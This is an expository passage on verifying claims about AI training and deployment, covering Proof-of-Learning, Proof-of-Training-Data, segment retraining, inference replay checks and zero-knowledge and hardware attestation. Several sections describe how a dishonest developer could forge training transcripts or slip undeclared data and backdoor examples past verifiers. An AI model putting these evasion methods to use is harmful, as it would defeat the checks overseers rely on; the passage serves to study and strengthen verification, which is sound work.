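An honest developer would fail this test if the tolerance were zero. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most developers use for training, splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units and in their memory delays, so they add the same numbers in different orders. With the right software settings, the researchers could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the results still differed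 between types.

The differences start tiny and grow because each training step builds on the last. Jia and colleagues measured this growth on an image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They compared the error with the distance between two models trained independently, with different starting weights and data order. Repeating a single step produced an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and data order produced an error of about 96% of it. Software options that force a fixed order of operations reduced this to about 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. These options did not help on a larger classifier.

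Replay therefore has to be done in short segments, each starting from the developer's own checkpoint, so that errors don't carry over from one segment to the next. Longer segments require fewer stored checkpoints but a looser tolerance for mismatches, which makes it easier for a dishonest developer to cheat.

### Forged transcripts

Later papers showed that a transcript can be forged with less computation than real training takes, contrary to what Jia and colleagues had argued. Some forgers chose starting weights close to the finished model. Others inserted invented checkpoints between two real ones, or made up or reordered data to steer the weights. Several of these forgeries relied on the tolerance for rounding errors. To save computation, Jia and colleagues had the verifier retrain only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. In *Proof-of-Learning is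 Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a forger who knows this rule can influence which segments the verifier picks. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Seven of the eight had also worked on the original proposal.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023 Choi and colleagues set a harder target. Proof-of-Learning only has to defeat forgers who spend less computation than the original training run. A Proof-of-Training-Data protocol should defeat any forger with feasible resources, because a large AI company may be willing to spend a lot to hide what it trained on. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

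- If the developer reports the true dataset, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports a different dataset, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. Choi and colleagues say their tools are heuristics and do not provably meet this definition.

A verifier needs to know that a training transcript is both faithful and unique. A transcript is faithful if the reported checkpoints came from training on the reported data. It is unique if the developer could not have found another dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. Without uniqueness, a forger could construct a false history in which every segment passes when the verifier retrains it.

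To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, which the developer must compute from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a random number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public algorithm turns the seed s into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. A forger can no longer tailor an item to the state the model will be in when it trains on that item, because that state depends on the seed, which can't be computed until the dataset is final. The verifier can recompute the seed from the items' hashes without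 seeing the items.

The forger could still hope that training from the prescribed start happens to end near the target weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is very unlikely. Renumbering the units in a layer of a neural network doesn't change its behaviour, and a layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible numberings. Each set of weights that training might produce is therefore one of an astronomical number of equally likely sets, and the forger needs a particular one. The argument assumes that these sets of weights lie far apart, which is false for some very simple models. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly when the assumption holds.

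### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

Faithfulness could in principle rest on retraining alone, but a verifier can afford to retrain only a few segments. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper check that covers all of them. A language model predicts text slightly better if it has just trained on that text, and the advantage fades as training continues. Let L(d, W) be the loss of checkpoint W on text d, a number that is higher when the model predicts the text badly. The memorisation of d is then

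M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out texts) − L(d, W)

The held-out texts come from the end of the shuffled order, and the developer must leave them out of training. For each segment i, the verifier looks at the jump in memorisation between the checkpoints before and after it:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the developer used d in segment i, the jump should be unusually large. One text is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. Suppose it takes 100 texts that the developer assigned to the segment and finds that 70 have a jump above the median for all the training data. If the assignment were false, about 50 would be above the median, and the probability of 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

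The same numbers limit how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of the held-out texts have jumps in the lowest tenth of the held-out range, and about the same share of skipped texts should too. If only 4% of a segment's declared texts fall in that tenth, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of them, because 10% of any larger share would be more than 4% of the declared texts.

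In the full protocol, the verifier recomputes the seed, confirms the starting weights, and runs these tests on every segment. It also looks for abrupt changes in the held-out loss and for segments where the weights moved unusually far. It then retrains every suspicious segment, plus a few random ones in case the developer cheated evenly throughout the run.

### The 2023 experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, or weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. Memorisation of a segment of data was highest just after the model trained on it, and this effect was clearer in the larger models.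 The effect weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The tests exposed several forgeries. When Choi and colleagues joined two separate runs into one transcript, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. A smooth series of invented checkpoints could hide the jump from a verifier who looked only at the loss, but those checkpoints had not memorised the data they were supposedly trained on. The test for skipped data distinguished honest segments from ones in which the developer had left out as little as 5% of the data.

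Undeclared data was harder to find. The memorisation test cannot detect it, because the verifier does not have the undeclared texts and so cannot measure the model's loss on them. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code to one segment, making up 5% of its data. The weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it produced weights measurably different from the reported checkpoint. This is quite close to the running example, in which the developer claims to have used no data from a banned category. However, the added code came to about 25 million tokens, whereas a few dozen dangerous documents might contain 100,000, or 0.02% of the segment.

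The new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as training did. The verifier runs the model on sampled texts equal in number to 4% of the training data, and each run takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. The 1.3% excludes retraining, which would add another 17% if the verifier repeated 3 of the 18 segments.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not detect small additions of data, so it cannot find individual copyrighted works or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It also misses small direct edits to the weights, and combinations of attacks might succeed where each would fail alone. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training material during the run and there is no finished dataset from which to compute the seed. This gap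 has become more serious since 2023, as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. A verifier could still retrain segments of such a run if the developer stored the generated texts and rewards, but it would lose the protection against tailored data.

### How many segments to retrain

The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. Suppose the verifier retrains 3 of them at random, and that retraining always exposes a false one. If the developer used undeclared data in 9 segments, the chance that all 3 draws miss is

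(9/18) × (8/17) × (7/16) ≈ 10%

so the verifier catches the developer about 90% of the time. If only one segment contains undeclared data, the chance of catching it is 3/18, or about 17%.

| Segments with undeclared data | Retrain 3 | Retrain 6 | Retrain 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 57% | 76% |
| 5 | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

These odds hold only if the developer commits to all its checkpoints before it learns which ones the verifier will draw. Even then, they make random retraining a poor defence against a developer that concentrates its cheating in one segment, unless a test that uses less compute can identify that segment.

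More checks also mean more false alarms. If rounding causes an honestly reported segment to fail 0.5% of the time, an honest developer has a 1.5% chance of failing at least one of 3 checks and a 39% chance of failing at least one of 100. Choi and colleagues recommend retraining a failed segment several more times to see whether the reported checkpoint still stands out from the verifier's own results.

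Retraining even one segment of a frontier model's training run takes a lot of computation. In the running example, 20,000 chips took about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each segment would take those chips three and a half hours. A verifier with 1,000 of the same chips would need about three days per segment, assuming that the smaller cluster is equally efficient. If a tenth of the segments were false, the verifier would need about nine weeks to retrain the 22 segments required for a 90% chance of finding a false one.

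The verifier may be unable to get the right chips, since some developers design their own. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and that the verifier could then retrain one of the shorter stretches between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, which would also help protect the weights and data. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier would not see the weights or data.

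### Successors

Later researchers have kept the idea of retraining random segments but changed what the verifier compares. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the lists of adjustments that training computes for every weight. The verifier retrains a segment, then computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one at its own end point and one at the developer's. Honest runs on several types of GPU, done beforehand, show how large the differences between gradients normally are, from the smallest to the largest. The segment passes only if the whole spread of differences stays within these limits, multiplied by three for safety. A single overall distance, like the one in Proof-of-Learning, can hide a large change to a small number of weights.

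Su and colleagues tested the method on language and image models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. It caught every shortcut they tried, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic. They also simulated a developer that knows the limits and manipulates the model as much as it can within them. That developer never changed the model's behaviour as intended, while Proof-of-Learning, Proof-of-Training-Data and one other method each failed to prevent this in at least one setting. When the limits were reused on other data, hardware or settings, the method rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average, and 1.1% in the worst case. Checking increased computation by 14.3%.

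OVIG suits a customer who pays somebody else to adapt a model. The customer publishes the data and settings in advance, so the check only has to establish whether the contractor followed them. A supervisor is in a weaker position, because the developer writes the recipe and might leave some of the training data out of it. Retraining would still show that the declared recipe does not produce the reported checkpoints, provided the difference is large enough.

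In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) asked whether a verifier could avoid retraining by checking only statistics that the developer records at each step, such as the average size of the gradient. Strong tampering showed up in these statistics. But when they copied genuine statistics into a fabricated run, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish it from an honest one, and only retraining exposed it. Their combined system rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs, in tests on models with at most 500,000 parameters. It requires the verifier to train a reference model, which brings the total computation to 1.5 to 2.3 times that of one full training run. That would be far too much for a frontier model.

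### Finding the first step where two runs differ

All these methods must tolerate some difference between the original computation and the replay, and a forger can hide changes within that tolerance. If two parties could repeat a computation exactly, they could compare short hashes instead of weights, and any difference would mean that someone had not followed the stated procedure.

Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across three types of GPU. The developer trains with extra digits and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences between the GPUs' results. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The developer therefore logs its rounding decisions near these midpoints, and the auditor copies them. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the log took about 20 megabytes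 per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for the weights that Proof-of-Learning would store. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The auditor repeats the run and compares a single hash with the developer's. If the hashes differ, the two sides search for the step where their runs diverged. In a run of 1,024 steps, they first compare their hashes after step 512. If these match, the problem lies in the second half, so they compare step 768, and so on. After ten comparisons they have found a single step that both began with identical weights and ended with different ones. A judge can then repeat only that step to see who is wrong, which gives the developer a way to contest a false accusation of cheating.

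*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further. A client gives the same job to two or more computing companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The companies don't have to keep a checkpoint of every step. They can save 20 during training, then rerun only the disputed stretch and save 20 more within it, continuing until they reach a single step. The total extra work is less than 6% of the run.

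The referee reaches the right answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest, but it will accept a false result if all of them are dishonest. The client also pays for the whole job at least twice, which is as unrealistic for a frontier training run as having a government repeat the run. It would be more practical to use a referee for disputes over single segments. The verifier would retrain a segment, and if the developer rejected the result, the supervisor would have a referee check the first operation on which they differ.

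Exact repetition is still some way from working on frontier training runs. Arun and colleagues make GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which increased training time for a model with 1 billion parameters by 67% on one type of GPU and by 374% on an older type. Their software works only for jobs that run on a single GPU and use a relatively high-precision number format. Frontier developers spread one run over thousands of chips and generally use lower precision to save time. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work.

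### Replaying a deployed model's outputs

The verifier checks the identity claim, that customers are using the model the developer tested, by replaying answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as the same problem as checking training. In both cases, the verifier reruns random parts of the workload, and additional constraints rule out false histories that a rerun alone would not catch.

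Checking a model's answers takes less computation than checking its training. A language model writes one token at a time and has to run again for each, but a verifier who already has the answer can feed all of it through the model at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generating the answer. Rounding is a problem here too, because the order of additions depends on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at that moment. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

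One solution is to compare the numbers inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier runs the declared model on the same text and checks that its own values are close enough to the recorded ones. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, and raised no false alarms across different GPUs and software.

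Karvonen and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. The tolerance was too loose to detect some small changes, such as quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. Worse, a fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could produce the answer some other way, then run the declared model over it and send a perfect fingerprint.

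Their alternative, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier agree on the random seed in advance, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier computes

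margin = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider sent)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "dog", 2.3 for "cat" and −3 for "bank". If the provider sent "cat", the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the provider sent "bank", the margin is 5.4, which rounding almost certainly could not explain. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest servers.

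With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a model stored in 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999. If the verifier compares one batch of text from each model, the altered model's batch will look more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The verifier needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect a range of other changes in an 8-billion-parameter model, with false alarms in 1% of honest batches. A small change in how randomly the model chooses its words was harder to detect in a larger model when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. A verifier that checks thousands of batches at a 1% false-alarm rate will flag dozens of honest ones, so it needs a second test before accusing a provider.

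Exact replay may eventually make these statistics unnecessary for some services. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, had recently adopted a method that makes answers repeatable. LLM-42's own design generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in a repeatable way and withholds any that do not match. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which independent operators rerun a request and compare the results bit for bit. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use different hardware and software.

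Commercial motives may help these tools spread. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anybody noticed. They also mention that outside providers of the Kimi K2 model got results that differed widely from the original's. Customers of an open-weight model can already run these checks because they can download the weights. With a closed model, the verifier needs access to the weights, the system prompt and a sample of real traffic.

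A developer that knows which requests the verifier will sample can answer those with the declared model and the rest with another. To prevent this, the developer should commit to a log of all its requests and answers before the verifier draws the sample. Even then, replay covers only the logged traffic, so it would miss a different model running on undeclared servers.

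## Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check a training run without seeing the developer's data and weights, which a verifier who retrains part of the run has to see. The developer trains the model, then computes a short file that proves the training followed the agreed procedure, and anyone can check the file. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks and for single fine-tuning steps on larger ones, but nobody has yet produced one for a frontier training run.

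### What the developer would prove

Suppose the developer has published commitments to a dataset, to the starting weights and to the finished weights. It would then prove roughly this statement:

*I hold a dataset and two sets of weights that match these commitments, and T steps of the agreed training procedure on that dataset turn the first set of weights into the second.*

An honest developer can produce a proof that passes if the statement is true. The chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement is negligible, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A signed log doesn't offer this protection, because a developer can easily sign one with the wrong number of steps.

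*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI company could prove its training to a government agency while keeping its data and weights private. However, the two sides must still agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which many developers also treat as secrets.

Like a signed log, the proof would not reveal banned material in the dataset or a second, undeclared run. The developer could separately prove that a public filtering program finds no banned material in the dataset, but this would not rule out material that the filter misses.

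### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Checking a product can take far less work than computing it. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

This test is known as Freivalds' algorithm. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let the developer claim that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then Br is (17, 23), and A(Br) and Cr both equal (63, 143). If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the check needs about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. A false product will almost never pass if the verifier draws r from a large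 enough range of numbers.

Zero-knowledge systems for AI use the sumcheck protocol, a more elaborate method with a similar purpose. The developer commits to the matrices and then answers random questions about them without revealing them. In practice, the questions usually come from a hash of the developer's earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online. For neural network operations other than addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs.

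### The systems built so far

A single use of a finished model is the easiest thing to prove. Such a proof is relevant to the identity claim because its purpose, according to *NanoZK* (2026), is to stop a provider from swapping in a cheaper model or returning an answer that the advertised model did not compute. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, name zkLLM as the fastest system for producing these proofs for large models.

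A training step is harder to prove because the proof has to cover how the model makes its predictions (the forward pass), how much each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and how the weights are then adjusted. Sun and colleagues proved all three for an image classifier. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did the same for a different image classifier with a system called Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

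*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It uses LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The timings below are from the 2025 preprint, *zkLoRA*.

| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
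| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second, averaged over many steps |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | About 250 seconds, plus 554 seconds for commitments |

zkDL is fast because it handles many steps together. Proving every operation in sequence took 49 seconds per step. Once the developer has committed to the intermediate values, it no longer has to prove the steps in order, so Sun and colleagues stacked similar operations from different layers and steps and proved them as one. Kaizen has a different advantage. Each new proof also covers the previous one, so at the end the verifier checks a single file of 1.36 megabytes in about a tenth of a second, however long the training took. For 100,000 steps, checking zkDL's proofs would take about five hours.

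*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives a later figure of 15 minutes per step for Kaizen. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the model being trained.

VeriLoRA's figure looks better for its size but covers only one training example. At that rate, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would take one chip about 185 days, not counting the commitments.

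### Whole numbers and long runs

The check A(Br) = Cr relies on exact arithmetic. AI chips round their floating-point results, so the two sides often differ slightly even when C was computed correctly. Existing proof systems avoid this by converting all values to whole numbers. Sun and colleagues multiplied each value by 2^16, so that 0.5 became 32,768.

The developer then proves a whole-number version of the training instead of the computation its chips performed. Peigné and colleagues consider this acceptable for a single answer but not for training, where the point is to show what the chips did. Rounding differences also grew from step to step in the replay experiments, so the whole-number version would probably end with different weights from those the developer deploys. A developer could train in whole numbers from the start, but Peigné and colleagues know of no frontier model pretrained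 entirely in whole numbers.

The other problem is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Every training step adds another forward pass, backward pass and weight update that the developer has to prove. Kaizen's method keeps the final proof short, but the developer still has to prove every step.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every training step is impractical for large language models with current techniques, so they prove the finished model's score instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, a figure they reached by adding up timings for separate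 operations. Committing to the weights would take about another half hour, but only once per model.

This method could tie a test score to a particular set of weights, which would help with the identity claim. Although its name stands for "proof of training", it doesn't show how the weights were produced, so it doesn't help with the compute or data claims.

### A design for frontier training runs

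Peigné and colleagues think the heavy computation and whole-number arithmetic result from how researchers have built these proofs so far, and that both are avoidable. In their design, published in June 2026, the developer proves only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, using the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. The design applies to pretraining dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

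Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It covers the layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the way chips exchange data, and the random seed that shuffles the dataset. The developer then publishes

c = H(H(specification), root of the dataset, root of the starting weights)

where each root is the top of a Merkle tree. The specification stays private, so the verifier learns little about the model's architecture beyond the number of layers and the approximate size. After publication, the auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer has to prove one complete training step on them. This "genesis proof" connects the commitment to a computation that the developer's machines can actually perform.

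During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that means about 35 gigabytes of data per step. Each step's hashes go into a public hash chain, so the developer cannot revise them later. Training must also be repeatable to the last bit, or an honest developer could not reproduce its own hashes when challenged.

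The developer makes all these records and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The design therefore adds an independent record of network traffic. The auditor installs a device on the cables between servers to hash all the traffic, and the developer's records must match those hashes. Programmable network cards with signed software could do the same job sooner, since many clusters could use them without new cabling, but they would offer weaker protection against an adversary who can tamper with the software or the supply chain.

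Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed, and reveals it only after signing the last link of the developer's hash chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove, so the developer learns what will be checked too late to move any cheating elsewhere. The developer reloads the weights for a chosen step, repeats the computation on its own chips, and gives the intermediate values to a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs.

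When the auditor chooses one entry in the output of a matrix multiplication, the program confirms that the row of inputs, the column of weights and the output entry all match the committed roots. It then multiplies the row by the column, rounding exactly as the chip does, and compares the result with the output entry. For a typical matrix in the 405-billion-parameter model, this takes 16,384 multiplications and additions. Peigné and colleagues estimate that each pair needs about 90 constraints, the basic equations from which the proof is built, or about 1.5 million per entry. If the developer's servers sent the value over the network, the program also checks that it appears in the right place in the traffic record.

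### Enforcing a compute limit

The developer can commit in advance to a limit on its total computation. The proof for each step then includes a running counter:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

The proof passes only if the total is within the limit. In the running example, the limit is 10^26 operations. If each step takes 10^21, the counter reaches the limit at step 100,000, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof for step 100,001. Keeping the counter adds negligible work.

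The auditor receives proofs only for the sampled steps, so the count in between depends on whether the developer kept to its specification. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit could use a larger model than it declared, more steps, or more data. Peigné and colleagues describe a cheap check for each:

- A wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which do not fit the committed Merkle tree. Extra layers would break the chain of hashes between one layer and the next.
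- Extra steps require extra communication between servers, so the auditor can count them in the traffic record.
- Extra data has to come from outside the committed dataset. If the developer trains on α times the declared amount, Q random checks of the training inputs will all miss the extra data with probability α^−Q. With twice the declared data, seven checks expose it 99% of the time. With 10% more, it takes 49.

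Checking a compute limit this way would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, which is very little for a run that costs $100 million. However, the check covers only the cluster the auditor is watching.

### What 4,605 random entries can catch

For other kinds of cheating, the auditor depends more on sampling. Peigné and colleagues propose checking 4,605 random entries in each matrix that the auditor selects. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

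0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

which is effectively zero. If 0.01% are wrong, it is

0.9999^4,605 ≈ 0.63

so the auditor catches the deviation only about 37% of the time. To get back to 10^−20, the auditor would have to check about 460,000 entries, which is a hundred times as much work. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has about 34 million entries, and 0.01% of those is roughly 3,400. It is unclear whether a developer could achieve anything useful by changing so few. Peigné and colleagues list the smallest change worth making as an open problem.

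These odds also assume that the auditor has picked a matrix with wrong entries. A run might have 100,000 steps, and the auditor can check only a small share of them. If 1% of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all. If only one step is false, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

The method is therefore much better suited to checking the compute claim than the data claim. A developer has to break a compute limit in thousands of steps to gain much, but could add a few dangerous documents in a single step. Peigné and colleagues also suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset, inside the proof, to show that the share of flagged material is below some threshold. A handful of documents among billions would probably escape that check too.

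### Estimates for an unbuilt system

The paper estimates the extra cost of training at 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. It also estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. Nobody has built the system, and the schedule depends on progress with 13 open problems.

Part of the overhead estimate is based on measurements. Peigné and colleagues made the training of a 7-billion-parameter model repeatable on eight chips. This slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so longer texts could push the overhead above the estimated range. Frontier developers also typically split single matrix multiplications among the chips in a server, which then have to exchange results. Settings that make this communication repeatable reduce its speed by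 64 to 89%, and the paper relies on custom software to recover the loss.

The developer may also need more storage than the estimate suggests. The estimate includes 81 terabytes, enough to keep the model's weights for the last 100 steps. Keeping them for 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Without that much storage, either the auditor has to issue its challenges before the developer deletes each batch of weights, or the developer has to rebuild old weights exactly from saved checkpoints.

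The $326,000 budget for challenges covers full checks of ten steps and 10,600 narrower checks. Most of the narrower checks test a single operation, so they could miss cheating elsewhere in the step. Checking 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, more than everything else in the estimate combined.

### The contrary estimate

The 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* was far less optimistic. According to Peigné and colleagues, it estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of training require about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, and it expected developers to lose the confidentiality of their model's architecture. Peigné and colleagues agree that this is accurate for existing systems, but they attribute it to how those systems work rather than to a limit on zero-knowledge verification in general.

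Judging by their own figures, the two sides seem to disagree less about the cost of a full proof than about whether anyone needs one. The new design would prove one complete step for about $14,000 because it checks a random sample and leaves nearly all of the computation unchecked. Checking every entry would take roughly 100,000 times as much work and cost more than $1 billion, for a step that costs about $1,000 to train. That is an overhead of about a million, similar to the pessimistic estimate.

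This may be a reasonable tradeoff, because much weaker odds than 10^−20 could deter a developer that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. But the result is a spot check with cryptographic privacy, and a supervisor should not treat it as proof of the whole run.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation at this scale?

Peigné and colleagues call a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation the riskiest milestone in their plan, because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters. Taken literally, this is wrong, because zkDL and Kaizen both covered the backward pass for networks with about 10 million parameters. Peigné and colleagues mention zkDL in their own survey of earlier work. VeriLoRA also covered the backward pass through models with up to 13 billion parameters, although it updated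 only the small added matrices.

Elsewhere the paper makes a narrower claim, that nobody has done this for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. These three systems don't contradict that, because zkDL and Kaizen worked on image classifiers and VeriLoRA left the original weights frozen. The earlier results are still encouraging because they show that zero-knowledge proofs can cover the backward pass, though not that doing so takes a practical amount of computation in floating-point arithmetic, where the shortcut for checking matrix products is not available.

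### What the design leaves out

The design doesn't yet cover several common practices of frontier developers, such as training mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which are selected as the model runs. The developer would have to commit to these selections at every step and prove that they were computed correctly.

Reinforcement learning is probably the more serious gap for a supervisor, as it is for Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer would have to prove how the model generated each training text and how the software calculated the reward. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with tasks with fixed rules for success, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, because there is no separate reward model to verify.

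When a run is spread over several data centres, different organisations may control the links between them, and the auditor needs a reliable record from each one. A similar problem arises inside a server, where chips exchange data over connections that the auditor's network device can't observe. Peigné and colleagues expect to handle all four cases by adding to the design.

Another difficulty is that chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. If the system requires exact agreement, a single fault looks the same as a deliberate change, and a developer might try to pass off cheating as a series of faults. The auditor also has to trust the network device, because the security analysis doesn't cover a developer that tampers with it or colludes with its operator.

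## Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can attest to a training run with less computational overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. A chip in the developer's server records which program the server loaded and signs a statement about it, which typically slows the work by a few percent to a few tens of percent. However, the supervisor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the machine.

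### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets somebody in another place check what software a computer is running. Suppose a supervisor wants to know that a server trained a model with an agreed program. The procedure has five steps:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over to it, beginning with code fixed in the hardware. A protected register combines them into a hash chain, so its final value depends on everything the server loaded. Engineers call this measured boot.
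2. The hardware or the software already loaded hashes the training program as well. The result, m, is the program's "measurement".
3. The program trains the model and computes d = H(inputs, outputs), where the inputs include the dataset and the output is the finished weights.
4. The chip signs m, d and a random number that the verifier has just sent, using a private key that ordinary software cannot read. The random number stops the developer from presenting an old report.
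5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to a key that the manufacturer publishes. It then compares m with the value for the agreed program, and d with the hashes of the declared data and weights.

If the program is public, the verifier can compute the expected m from the source code. Otherwise, it has to rely on somebody who has read the code.

Faking the number of training steps is much harder with an attested program that counts its own steps than with an ordinary log, because changing the program also changes m. Attestation can therefore show that a record was true when the developer made it, provided that the program is sound and the hardware is intact. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) stresses that attestation shows which software processed an input, not whether the software reached a good decision.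 Attestation also misses undeclared runs on other machines, as does a signed log.

### Three kinds of trusted hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component found in most servers. It stores and signs measurements but does not shield the running training program from other software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides that protection by encrypting the program's memory and blocking access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. Older TEEs protected single programs in areas called enclaves. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

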